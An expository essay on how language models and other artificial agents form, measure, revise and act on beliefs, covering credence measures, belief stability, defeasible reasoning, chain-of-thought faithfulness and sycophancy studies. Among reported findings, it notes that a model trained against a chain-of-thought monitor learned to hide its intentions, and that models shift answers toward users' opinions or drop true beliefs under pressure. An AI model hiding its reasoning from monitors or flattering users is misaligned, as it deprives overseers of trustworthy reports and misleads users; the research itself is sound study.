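Even if coherence norms apply, it is hard to tell whether a model is violating them, because inconsistent answers might be a failure of rationality or might accurately reflect inconsistent training text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing these explanations by training models on text whose consistency researchers control.

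Some argue that conditionalisation doesn't apply to present language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for one. This seems too strict for an agent that reads documents and sees test results, since both bear on whether its claims are true. How well models update on such information, and whether they act on their beliefs, are separate questions.

### Turning token probabilities into a credence

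A model's probabilities are about which token comes next, whereas a credence is about whether a proposition is true. Hofweber and colleagues link the two with the *Minimal Assent Connection*. They consider the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities the model gives to every way of agreeing, such as "yes" or "sure". This total is *as*(*p*). They add up the probabilities of every way of disagreeing to get *ds*(*p*). The model's credence is then

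*cr*(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*))

Suppose a model is asked whether the pump's seal is cracked. It gives a probability of 0.20 to "yes", 0.04 to other ways of agreeing, 0.48 to "no" and 0.03 to other ways of disagreeing. The remaining 0.25 goes to other replies, such as declining to answer. The model's credence is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.51) = 0.32. Using only "yes" and "no" gives an approximation of 0.20/0.68, or about 0.29.

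The formula doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are coherent. If the model's credence that the seal is *not* cracked, calculated in the same way, were 0.60, its two credences would add up to 0.92 instead of 1. The lack of a guarantee is an advantage, because researchers couldn't detect incoherence with a measure that made every model coherent. For a similar reason, the formula doesn't count replies like "I am quite sure that *p*" as a separate kind of agreement, so researchers can check whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence.

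Hofweber and colleagues say that the method measures only *revealed* belief and would fail for a model that lies. It can also fail for an honest model. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.32 that the seal is cracked and always gives the more likely answer. It will almost certainly answer "no", so the formula will assign it a credence close to 0, as it would a model with a credence of 0.05. The difference matters because the first model should shut the pump down and the second should leave it running. The formula works only if a model's chance of answering "yes" rises steadily with its confidence, and testing this would require another way to measure confidence.

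### How firmly models hold their beliefs

Two beliefs with the same credence can differ in how easily other information would overturn them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give an example in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. A model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, so its belief about Oslo is more fragile.

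A belief's *graded stability* is measured by taking as given, one at a time, each other statement that the model doesn't disbelieve. The score is the proportion of those statements that leave the belief's probability above the model's threshold for believing. The probability estimates came from probes that classified statements as true, false or neither. The tests covered 12 open-weight models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

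Typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A statement's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in stability. The probabilities almost never met the researchers' coherence conditions exactly, but making them coherent typically required adjustments of only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points.

Dies and colleagues then matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge the model about each one three times. The model's support for its first answer moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. The evidence for a general tendency is therefore stronger than the evidence about any single model. Movement included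 increases in support as well as decreases, so it did not always mean that the model gave in.

Low stability can be rational. Suppose the updating pump agent's credence that the seal is sound is 0.95, its threshold for belief is 0.7, and it doesn't yet know whether the alarm has sounded. If it learns that the alarm has sounded, its credence should fall to 0.68, which is below the threshold. Giving up the belief in that case would lower the belief's stability score, but an agent that kept it would be ignoring its evidence. Dies and colleagues therefore present stability as a description of a model's beliefs, not a score for developers to maximise.

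In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested beliefs that should be especially hard to dislodge. The five propositions were that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They put the same 20 challenges to every model in a single conversation and repeated this in five fresh conversations. Some challenges appealed to friendship or trust and others used general sceptical arguments, but none offered specific evidence against the proposition. A model failed if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement.

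All sixteen models tested, eight available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, gave in at some point. The October models usually did so within three to eight turns. Some of the newer models resisted appeals to friendship but gave in to arguments about knowledge. Typically, a model conceded that its confidence was only a product of its training, then took this as a reason to doubt a particular fact, and then abandoned the fact.

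Sokol and colleagues used a severe test, recording a failure at a given turn if a model gave way in even one of the five conversations. Models sometimes returned to their original position later. The researchers didn't put people through the same conversations, so their results don't show that people would do better. They conclude only that the models didn't treat these propositions as core beliefs under the test conditions.

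Suspending judgement is also easier to defend than endorsing a falsehood. A model that learns its training may be unreliable has some reason to trust its conclusions less, like the juror whom the expert contradicted. But a general doubt about training is no reason to conclude that the Earth is flat, and a poor reason to stop believing that 2 + 2 = 4.

### Why norms for believers should apply to an artefact

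Hofweber and colleagues derive a model's norms of rationality from what its states are for. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue instead that AI researchers base their norm of rationality on descriptions of how people *actually* reason, because they want machines to reason as people do. Psychologists and philosophers, by contrast, use norms of rationality to prescribe how people *ought* to reason.

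They also object to equating rationality with maximising utility. They argue that if maximising utility is the norm for good behaviour, it is an ethical standard, so nobody could act rationally but unethically. This doesn't follow if the utility function represents the agent's own goals, which can be as terrible as the madman's wish for a nuclear war.

Their main claim fits research that tries to reproduce human common sense, but it fits probability theory and expected utility theory less well, because people often violate both, as Allais's lotteries and the jazz-playing accountant show. If ordinary human reasoning were the standard, a pump agent that made a common human mistake about probabilities would meet it. Besold and Uckelman acknowledge that some AI research ignores human reasoning or tries to avoid its flaws. But their claim has a new application in language models, because pretraining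 rewards a model for reproducing patterns in what people write, including their mistakes.

A simpler reason to apply epistemic norms to a machine is that people rely on it. The pump's operators need its credences to fit the evidence, even if people don't usually reason that way and the machine has no goals of its own. This is a form of source-instrumentalism in which the ends belong to the users. It gives designers a reason to build machines that meet the epistemic standard, but it doesn't show that the machine has a reason to meet it. The reason also wouldn't apply to a model that someone uses only to write fiction. Moral limits on what a system may believe about people would need a separate justification.

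### When odd behaviour is irrational

Even if norms of rationality apply to a model, not every strange output violates them. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare interpreting such outputs to studying an unfamiliar culture, where social scientists must decide whether to regard strange behaviour as irrational or look for another explanation. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist methods social scientists have developed for such cases, which they think can help us judge when a model's behaviour is irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better.

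If an agent monitoring a pump reads in the log that the alarm has sounded and still reports that the seal is almost certainly fine, it has handled its evidence badly. If a software fault cut off the log before the alarm entry, the same report fits the evidence the agent had, and an engineer should repair the log. Millière and Buckner likewise distinguish a system's performance from its underlying competence. A model can fail a test because of an unrelated obstacle, or pass it by exploiting a superficial pattern.

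What changes a model's behaviour can help separate the two kinds of explanation. When a model agrees that the Earth is flat because a user has appealed to their friendship, nothing in the conversation bears on the Earth's shape, so training that rewarded agreeable answers may explain the change better than a bad inference does. When a newer model resists that appeal but gives in to a sceptical argument, the case for calling the result irrational is stronger, because the model is at least responding to something that resembles a reason. But Sokol and colleagues observed only the models' outputs, and a model that was just playing along could have produced the same ones.

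## Artificial doxastic rationality: what a machine's belief rests on

When a model drops a belief after reading a sceptical argument, its doxastic rationality depends on whether it did so because of the argument, and its words alone don't settle that. "Artificial doxastic rationality" would be a natural name for this standard applied to machines, but the phrase has no settled meaning, and no published definition has been found. The nearest established usage is in Betz and Richardson's *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, which uses "doxastic agents" for systems that hold beliefs and "epistemic agents" for systems that also acquire knowledge. This usage is different because a system could be a doxastic agent even if it picked its beliefs at random.

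The three-part definition of doxastic rationality applies readily to machines. The machine must have the belief (or a belief-like state), its evidence must support the belief, and the belief must depend on that evidence in an appropriate way. Turri's example of the basketball fan shows that dependence alone isn't enough. Wedgwood would look for a disposition that yields rational beliefs across a range of cases. The third condition is easier to investigate in machines than in people, because engineers can alter a program's memory and run the same case a thousand times.

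### OSCAR's reasons and defeaters

John Pollock's OSCAR, which has been running in some form since the early 1990s, was an early attempt to build a program that believes things for good reasons. Pollock explains in *OSCAR* that he started from how little any agent knows. Someone adopting a kitten, for example, knows a little about a few kittens and nothing about the rest. With so little knowledge, an agent can't rely on deduction alone. It must also accept conclusions that its evidence only makes probable, and be ready to withdraw them.

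OSCAR reasons with inference schemes, such as concluding that an object is red if it looks red. Each scheme provides a *defeasible* reason, which further information can defeat. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a reliable colleague's statement that the object isn't red. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt the inference, but not a reason to think the conclusion is false. Under red light, for example, the object would look red whatever its colour, so its appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red.

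Suppose a robot that sorts machine parts reasons in this way:

1. A part looks red, so the robot concludes that it is red.
2. The robot notices a red lamp above the bench and infers that red light is falling on the part. This undercuts the first inference, so the robot withdraws its conclusion. It doesn't conclude that the part isn't red, because a red part would look the same.
3. The robot learns that the lamp is unplugged. This defeats its reason for thinking the light is red, so it can conclude once more that the part is red.

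The robot's belief about the part changed twice, although its camera image of the part stayed the same. To handle such cases, OSCAR keeps an *inference graph*, a network of its arguments that records which conclusions it drew from which others. A separate calculation then determines which conclusions stand, given all the arguments so far.

OSCAR can't rule out every possible defeater before accepting a conclusion, because no algorithm can decide in general whether an argument for a given conclusion exists. It therefore accepts conclusions provisionally, and may withdraw one after further reasoning even if it has learned nothing new. Pollock calls such reasoning "doubly defeasible".

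The inference graph comes close to recording explicitly what each belief is based on. Removing a premise also removes every conclusion that depends on it alone. The default pump agent, whose credence came from a random number generator, would have no argument to enter in such a graph.

But the graph doesn't guarantee that the inferences are good. If designers gave OSCAR a scheme for inferring anything from any two premises, it would accurately record bad inferences. Pollock says that getting the undercutting defeaters right is often the hardest part of specifying a scheme. On 212 test problems in pure deduction, OSCAR was on average 40 times faster than Otter, a leading theorem prover. It never became a complete agent, though, because it still needed sensors, a means of acting and many more inference schemes.

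### Thinking about what to believe and what to do

OSCAR separates *epistemic cognition*, which produces beliefs, from *practical cognition*, which sets goals, chooses plans and carries them out. Practical cognition sends questions to epistemic cognition and gets beliefs back. An agent planning to make a peanut butter sandwich might find that it doesn't know where the peanut butter is. It then acquires the goal of finding out, which may require another plan. If the agent later withdraws a belief that a plan relied on, it should withdraw or repair the plan.

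In a book manuscript, *Rational Cognition*, Pollock argues that epistemic cognition can't just be practical cognition about what to believe. An agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can decide what to do. If it had to decide whether to adopt each of those beliefs, it would need further beliefs first, and could never start.

He adds that the two respond differently to ties. If two equally trustworthy people disagree about whether it is raining, you should suspend judgement. But a donkey halfway between two equally good bales of hay should pick one at random instead of starving.

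These arguments count against Doyle's economic approach, which treats every belief as a choice. They still allow an agent to choose what to think about, as in Pollock's example of a student who decides to do the easy exam questions first.

Pollock also thought that the right way to judge an agent depends on its purpose. *Rational cognition in Oscar* (Pollock, 1999) contrasts *goal-oriented* agents, which carry out narrow tasks, with *anthropomorphic* agents, which help people to reason and decide. How a goal-oriented agent does its job matters little, but an anthropomorphic agent has to draw conclusions that are rational by human standards.

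Treating rational conclusions as just another goal and scoring agents on how well they achieve it would still require a standard for judging each conclusion, because the score would have to measure how rational an agent's individual conclusions tend to be. In the 2000 version of *Rational cognition in OSCAR*, Pollock doubts that anyone could construct such a score. A score that counted only true conclusions would not need a standard of rationality, but the default agent could do well on it by luck.

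### Language models that train on their own conclusions

What a language model tends to affirm depends at first on what people wrote in its training text, not on a list of inference schemes. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* compares this text to hearsay. Relying on it might explain some of the contradictions in models' answers. In 2021, for example, the model XLM-RoBERTa put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw.

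Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, trace such contradictions to a known problem with voting. Suppose three authors rank three cities from north to south. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent. But two authors out of three put A north of B, two put B north of C, and two put C north of A. A model whose credences matched these votes would have a credence of 0.67 in each of these three statements, even though they can't all be true.

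To test this explanation, Betz and Richardson trained small models from scratch on texts by simulated authors, each with consistent beliefs. The texts were in an artificial language that could only describe the order of 200 items. On questions where most authors had an opinion, the models' credences came close to the authors' vote shares. Some models violated up to one in five of the sampled consistency constraints, and models tended to be less consistent when their authors' combined votes were less consistent (the correlation was 0.54).

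As a remedy, Betz and Richardson proposed *self-training*. They prompted each model with statements it strongly believed, let it continue the text, and trained it on the result. In one group of models, trained on texts by 15 authors who disagreed widely and wrote only about items fairly close together in the order, violations fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement.

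The models had learned to write texts in which later statements often followed from earlier ones, so they sometimes wrote conclusions to which they gave low credence. Training on those conclusions then raised the models' credence in them. Betz and Richardson see this as a rational way to revise beliefs, because the model comes to believe a statement after deriving it from others it believes. If they are right, the new belief has a basis, but only in the model's other beliefs. The procedure doesn't check those beliefs against the true order, so a model could become more consistent but less accurate.

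Betz and Richardson's second study tested how models respond to new evidence. They trained 60 models on 60 sets of texts and put each through four separate runs of self-training, which gave 240 models. They then gave each model a statement that contradicted something all the writers of its training texts had assumed. When self-training continued with this statement included, the models came to believe it fully and adjusted related beliefs, with no significant loss of probabilistic coherence. Their credences moved towards those that conditionalisation requires but didn't reach them. Betz and Richardson call the models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents".

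Without self-training, models that trained on the new statement together with a record of their old beliefs became incoherent. Their violations of the ordering constraints more than quadrupled, and their credences carried almost no information. This comparison is the best evidence in either study that the models' own inferences made a difference. However, runs of the same model sometimes responded to evidence in very different ways, and Betz and Richardson couldn't explain why. The experiments also used a much simpler language and far smaller models than today's systems do, so they show what self-training can do but not whether it has the same effect in those systems.

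### Testing whether an answer depends on the displayed reasons

Current reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. If the answer depends on this text, people can find the model's reasons by reading it, much as they could by inspecting OSCAR's inference graph. But the model might reach an answer early and then write reasons that fit it. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

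An investigator can test this by altering a stated reason and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a reasoning model monitors the pump. It reads that 5% of seals are cracked and that the alarm has sounded, writes that the chance of a crack is therefore about 32%, and decides to shut the pump down. The investigator goes back to where the model wrote "5%", changes it to "1%", and lets the model continue from there. With a prior of 1%, the chance of a crack given the alarm is only about 8%, below the shutdown threshold, so a model that relies on its written premise should now leave the pump running.

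If the model still shuts the pump down, it may have decided to do so before writing anything. Or it may have silently corrected the figure using the records, which still give 5%, so the investigator should change the records as well. If the model shuts the pump down whatever the records contain, its answer doesn't depend on that evidence. Changing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the pump, should make no difference. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so each version needs many runs.

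If the answer changes, the premise matters, but the model may still be using it badly. A tester could try several figures and compare the model's credence with the correct one each time. This would expose a rule like the adding agent's, which raises its credence by 0.27 after every alarm, and it comes close to testing for the kind of disposition Wedgwood has in mind.

Recent findings suggest that models' statements about themselves can be a poor guide to what drives their answers. Agolli cites two studies from 2026 about when models decline to answer a question. In one, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found causal evidence that internal representations of confidence drive these decisions. In the other, Jiawei Wang and colleagues found that models' stated confidence doesn't guide the decisions, even when wrong answers are penalized so heavily that declining is the best choice.

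Models can also contain information about their errors that they don't report. Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to distinguish a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. On one dataset, a probe scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Jack Lindsey planted known concepts in models' activations and then asked the models about their internal states. The most capable models succeeded in only about 20% of trials under the best conditions.

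Training can make the reasons a model displays even less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought eventually learned to hide its intentions from it.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared models' explanations with their results on two engineering tasks. In compiler optimisation, which adjusts how a program turns source code into machine instructions, the models could observe little of what determined success. Their actions succeeded more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. When choosing settings for training another model, they could observe much more, and their explanations were correct more often than their actions succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks.

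These results show that a coherent explanation is weak evidence that a model knows why its action works. They are less relevant to faithfulness, because a false explanation can still be the model's real reason. An engineer who chooses a good setting because of a mistaken theory has still based the choice on that theory.

### Whether language models base beliefs on reasons

Chacón Sartori thinks that evaluators should also require a proper basing relation between a model's explanation and its action, and that language models lack one. One argument is that training rewards explanations people find compelling, whether or not they report what produced the answer, so the explanations stay coherent even when they have nothing to do with the model's success. Others argue that models only follow statistical patterns, so they can appear to reason without following norms of inference.

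The first argument gives us more reason to distrust a model's explanations than to conclude that none of its beliefs has a basis. People also invent reasons for what they have done, and nobody concludes from this that no human belief has a basis. A model might base one answer on the evidence it is given and another on a habit from training, so we have to ask what each answer is based on separately.

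The second argument's description of how a model works doesn't settle the issue, because a model could learn from statistical patterns to update its credence correctly whenever the crack rate changes. On a causal account of basing, if altering the records changes the model's credence in the right way, that is good evidence that the credence is based on the records. On a doxastic account, the model would also need to believe that the records support its conclusion, which is harder to test.

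*“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, discussed a more demanding idea of inference. According to its abstract, research on faithfulness has mostly looked at patterns of inputs and outputs. Philosophers have tended to say that someone who makes a rational inference interprets the evidence in a certain way and draws the conclusion because of that interpretation. The speaker grants that this may make inference sound too intellectual, but thinks the idea could help engineers design agents that are better at judging their own reliability.

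Whether present models make inferences in this richer sense is an open question, but requiring such inferences seems too strict as a minimum standard for machines. The updating pump agent has no view about why alarms are evidence of cracks, yet it still reaches its credence in the right way for the right reason. Requiring an agent to interpret evidence makes more sense if it has to defend its conclusions or decide whether to trust them.

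### An agent that rejects its own conclusion

An agent that assesses its own reasoning can believe something while judging that it is not justified in believing it, a condition called *epistemic akrasia*. Agolli's software agent correctly infers from source code that a library is vulnerable. A reliable evaluator then mistakenly warns the agent that its reasoning is faulty, without finding a specific error. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but still believes that the library is vulnerable.

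If an agent concludes through self-assessment that it isn't justified in believing something, it seems obvious that it should stop believing it. Agolli calls this requirement *Self-Assessment Authority*. Designers can enforce it with a *veto*, a rule that deletes any conclusion that fails the self-assessment.

Even if akrasia is always irrational, the veto doesn't follow, because the agent could also end the conflict by giving up its judgement about the belief. Philosophers disagree about which should go:

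- On *defeat views*, the warning cancels the support from the source code, so the agent should drop the belief.
- On Michael Titelbaum's *right-reason view*, nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so the agent should drop the mistaken judgement.
- On *level-splitting views*, the code can support the belief while the warning supports the judgement, so the agent may keep both.

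Defenders of the first view point out that an akratic agent could reason, "The library is vulnerable, so the warning must be misleading." It could dismiss any criticism of a conclusion in the same way, by assuming that the conclusion is true.

A better defence of the veto treats it as a policy. If an agent can't tell which warnings are mistaken, it can only accept them all or ignore them all. When most warnings are right, accepting them all works better. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people can't normally do better, because ignoring only the misleading warnings would require them to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

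Agolli replies that a machine might have this sensitivity, because the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion might use an internal signal of sound reasoning that the self-assessment can't access. In a 2025 study by Kumaran and colleagues, for example, a model's internal confidence in an answer predicted whether it would change the answer after contrary advice. But that study and the one with probes concern whether answers are correct, and bad reasoning can produce correct answers. Agolli acknowledges that no study has measured a signal of soundness or shown that any current system has the required combination.

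### A thousand warnings

Agolli gives a numerical example to show what such a signal could do. In it, 1,000 conclusions have each received a warning. The warning is right for the 900 that came from defective reasoning and wrong for the 100 that came from sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns one point, keeping a defective one loses a point, and dropping a conclusion scores nothing.

An agent without a signal scores 0 if it drops every conclusion and 100 − 900 = −800 if it keeps them all, so it should heed every warning. If a signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones, an agent that keeps only the conclusions with the signal will keep 95 sound ones and 45 defective ones, and score 95 − 45 = 50.

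This works only if the signal is more than nine times as likely when the reasoning is sound as when it is defective, because defective conclusions are nine times as common as sound ones. In the example it is 19 times as likely. If the signal were present in 11% of the defective cases, the agent would keep 99 defective conclusions and score −4, which is worse than heeding every warning.

Agolli then gives the self-assessment some information of its own, such as the result of an imperfect check on the inference. It approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and otherwise rejects it:

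| Signal | Check | Sound | Defective | Self-assessment | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Approves | Keeps |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 | Rejects | Keeps |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Approves | Drops |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 | Rejects | Drops |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But a veto would affect only the 101 conclusions in the second row, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of those. The veto would therefore lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. A self-assessment that is reliable overall can still be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent, because in those cases it conflicts with a good signal.

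The self-assessment is still useful. Suppose the agent also reports the conclusions it keeps, with the same scoring, and can have any of them fully checked first for a deduction of 0.2 points each. Without checks, reporting the 101 conclusions that failed the self-assessment would add 57 − 44 = 13 points. Checking them all and reporting only the sound ones would add 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the 39 conclusions that passed would reduce their score from 37 to 30.2. The agent does best by keeping all 140 conclusions and checking only those that failed the self-assessment.

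### Why agreement is a poor training target

Designers might drop the veto and instead reward an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. But an agent can make them agree by making either one worse. Agolli describes an auditing agent that concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the agent's self-assessment correctly judges the conclusion unsupported, but the agent keeps the conclusion when it should drop it. The conflict looks the same in the software agent, but that agent should keep its conclusion and improve its self-assessment.

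Two groups of 1,000 warned conclusions each contain 100 sound ones. In both groups, the self-assessment rejects everything and the agent keeps 140 conclusions. In the first group, 95 of those 140 are sound, so a veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 0. In the second, only 45 of the 140 are sound, so a veto would raise the score from −50 to 0. A rule based only on how often the agent and its self-assessment conflict would treat both groups the same way.

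The opposite of a veto is an *echo*, a self-assessment that approves whatever the agent keeps. This produces perfect agreement but adds no information. An agent rewarded for agreement could learn either behavior.

Agolli finds signs of both problems in existing research, though no study has trained a model for exactly this kind of agreement. Jie Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their answers without outside feedback changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. David Africa and Hans Ting found that when models' own grades determined their rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

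### Comparative Authority

Agolli's alternative is a principle called *Comparative Authority*. When an agent keeps a conclusion that fails its self-assessment, the failure is a reason to examine the conclusion but not automatically a reason to withdraw it. Designers should let the self-assessment force a withdrawal only if they have evidence that this helps the agent separate sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Reliable information that guides decisions about which conclusions to keep should also be able to correct the self-assessment, but the self-assessment shouldn't merely repeat those decisions.

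A conflict should prompt a check of the disputed inference using a different method from the one that produced it. Meanwhile, the self-assessment can influence actions more than beliefs. The software agent could keep believing the library is vulnerable, mark the finding as contested in its report, and postpone any irreversible step.

One objection is that akrasia is still a defect here, because it arises only when one part of the agent lacks information that another part has. Agolli largely accepts this. If the self-assessment could use the signal, it would approve all 101 disputed conclusions, because 57 of them are sound, and the conflict would disappear. The example therefore shows that akrasia can be better than a veto in a badly connected agent, not that akrasia is rational. Whether the software agent's belief is doxastically rational is a further question. The belief rests on a sound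 inference, but on a defeat view the warning has cancelled the support that the inference provided.

It is also unclear whether the two conflicting states would belong to a single agent. If a language model states a conclusion in response to one prompt and calls it unjustified in response to another, that alone isn't akrasia. Agolli proposes two interventions to test for akrasia. The first alters the signal but keeps the warning the same, which should affect whether the agent keeps its conclusion but leave its self-assessment unchanged. The second alters the evaluator's record but keeps the signal strong, which should change the self-assessment but not whether the agent keeps its conclusion. A system that failed this test might just have two processes with conflicting outputs, but its designers would still have to decide when one should overrule the other.

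## How language models update beliefs and act on them

Suppose a language model looks after the pump. After the alarm, it reports a 32% chance that the seal is cracked, then leaves the pump running. Like the passive agent, it may have the right credence but make the wrong choice. Or the reported figure might be a poor measure of what the model believes, or its credence might have changed between the report and the decision. Each fault needs a different fix, so it helps to test how a model updates its beliefs separately from how it acts on them.

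### Comparing a model's answers with Bayes' rule

Language models often move towards the opinions users express, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. This is hard to distinguish from rational updating, because other people's opinions can be evidence. If an experienced engineer thinks a seal is cracked, an agent should usually become more confident that it is.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tested whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked the model how likely an outcome X was, how likely some evidence E would be if X happened, and how likely E would be if X didn't happen. They then used Bayes' rule, as we did to get from 0.05 to 0.32 for the pump, to calculate how likely X should be given E. They also asked the model for this probability directly, and called the difference between the two figures the model's *Bayesian error*.

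Calculating this error doesn't require knowing whether X is true, so the method also works for moral questions. But it tests only coherence, and a model can be coherent while ignoring its evidence.

To isolate the effect of a user's opinion, Atwell and colleagues worded the final question in three ways. In the first, they asked the model to suppose that E happens. In the second, someone with a common first name believed that X would happen because of E. The third presented the same opinion as the user's own, beginning with "I believe". If the model moves further towards X with the third than with the second, the extra movement depends only on who holds the opinion.

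Here is an invented example in the style of their prompts. Two people are haggling over a used bicycle. X is that they reach a deal, and E is that both are willing to compromise. A model puts the chance of a deal at 50%. It puts the chance of E at 80% if there is a deal and 40% if there isn't. Given E, its credence in a deal should be

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

Now imagine two models that both gave those answers but respond differently to the final question:

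| Opinion in the prompt | Eager model | Stubborn model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A stranger's | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| The user's | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Both models move by 0.10 when the user gives an opinion, and by half as much when a stranger does. The eager model was already slightly too confident, so the user's opinion increases its error from 0.03 to 0.13. The stubborn model hadn't responded to the evidence, so the user's opinion reduces its error from 0.17 to 0.07.

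The stubborn model's new credence is closer to what its evidence supports, but the model hasn't improved by the doxastic standard, because the evidence didn't cause the change. If the user had expected the deal to fail, the same tendency would probably have moved the model's credence the wrong way.

### How far models moved towards the user

Atwell and colleagues tested six models on forecasting how conversations would end, and on judging whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was socially acceptable. All six moved further towards a user's opinion than towards a third party's. Measured in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, the difference was 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Shifts of these sizes would take a model from 50% to about 52% and 76%. Today's best models are far more capable than any of the six, so the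 effects may differ in size for them.

The effect on Bayesian error depended on where the model started, as in the bicycle example. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had already gone past the Bayesian answer and then moved further towards the user, its error rose by 0.03. When it had fallen short, moving towards the user reduced its error by 0.09. GPT-4o mini's error rose by 0.10 in the first case and fell by 0.10 in the second. Error had to rise in the first case, because moving further past a target always increases the distance from it, so the experiment measured only the size of the rise. A fall in the second case was not guaranteed, because a model could have overshot the Bayesian answer.

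An increase is not necessarily irrational, because the Bayesian answer takes E into account but not the opinion. A model that sensibly gave the opinion some weight could therefore end up further from that answer. The comparison with a stranger partly solves this problem, because an anonymous user's opinion seems no more informative than an anonymous stranger's. However, a model might assume that a user who asks about a negotiation knows more about it than a stranger does.

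The results also depended on how the researchers asked for probabilities. With no opinion in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's error was 0.20 when they asked for a probability directly and 0.42 when they asked how many times out of ten the model would predict the outcome. Like the formula of Hofweber and colleagues, the second method doesn't measure credence if a model always gives the likelier answer.

Atwell and colleagues then tried to train the inconsistency out of Llama 3.2 1B. One method fine-tuned the model on 600 cases in which its own answers had come closest to Bayes' rule. This significantly reduced its Bayesian error, and the extra movement towards users fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But its movement towards third parties rose from about zero to 0.66, so much of the apparent improvement came from deferring to them as well. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question, the total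 movement towards the user's opinion rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

A second method trained the model to prefer the more consistent of two candidate answers. This reduced the total movement, whether the researchers took one answer or five, and reduced Bayesian error. Neither result shows that the model now bases its credences on the evidence, since training could make its answers more consistent without making them depend on the evidence in the right way.

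### One belief behind sixteen answers

BASIL treats a model's stated probabilities as its beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) instead treats a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. It tests whether a single number can explain a model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

The study used 500 cases from each of three areas. In the first, models decided whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

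For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, with the answer given as a number, as a range or on a verbal scale. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these asked for a plain decision, and the other 12 presented four thresholds in three ways each.

We can illustrate the three presentations with the pump, where a needless shutdown loses 10 units and a missed crack loses 90 more than a shutdown would. A prompt could therefore:

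- tell the model to shut the pump down if the chance of a crack is above 10%;
- tell it that missing a crack is nine times as bad as a needless shutdown;
- offer it a bet that wins nine points if the seal is cracked and loses one point if it isn't.

An agent that maximises expected value would act at the same credence, 0.1, in all three cases.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model to the answers. It assigns each case a *latent belief* between 0 and 1, and assumes that a higher belief always makes the language model more likely to take the action that suits a "yes" answer. For each decision, it estimates the belief at which the language model is equally likely to act or not. For new cases, they inferred the latent belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. If a language model's answers to different prompts were unrelated, these predictions would fail.

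For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions had a *concordance* (a measure of how well they rank cases) of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. They explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

The predictions for the best models also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the statistical model to two of the areas or two of the presentations and tested it on the third. This makes it less likely that they had only found a separate pattern for each type of prompt.

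A stated probability was a good measure of the latent belief in the strongest models. On its own, it achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. It was a significantly worse measure in weak models. This somewhat supports methods like BASIL's, but mainly for models stronger than most of those Atwell and colleagues tested.

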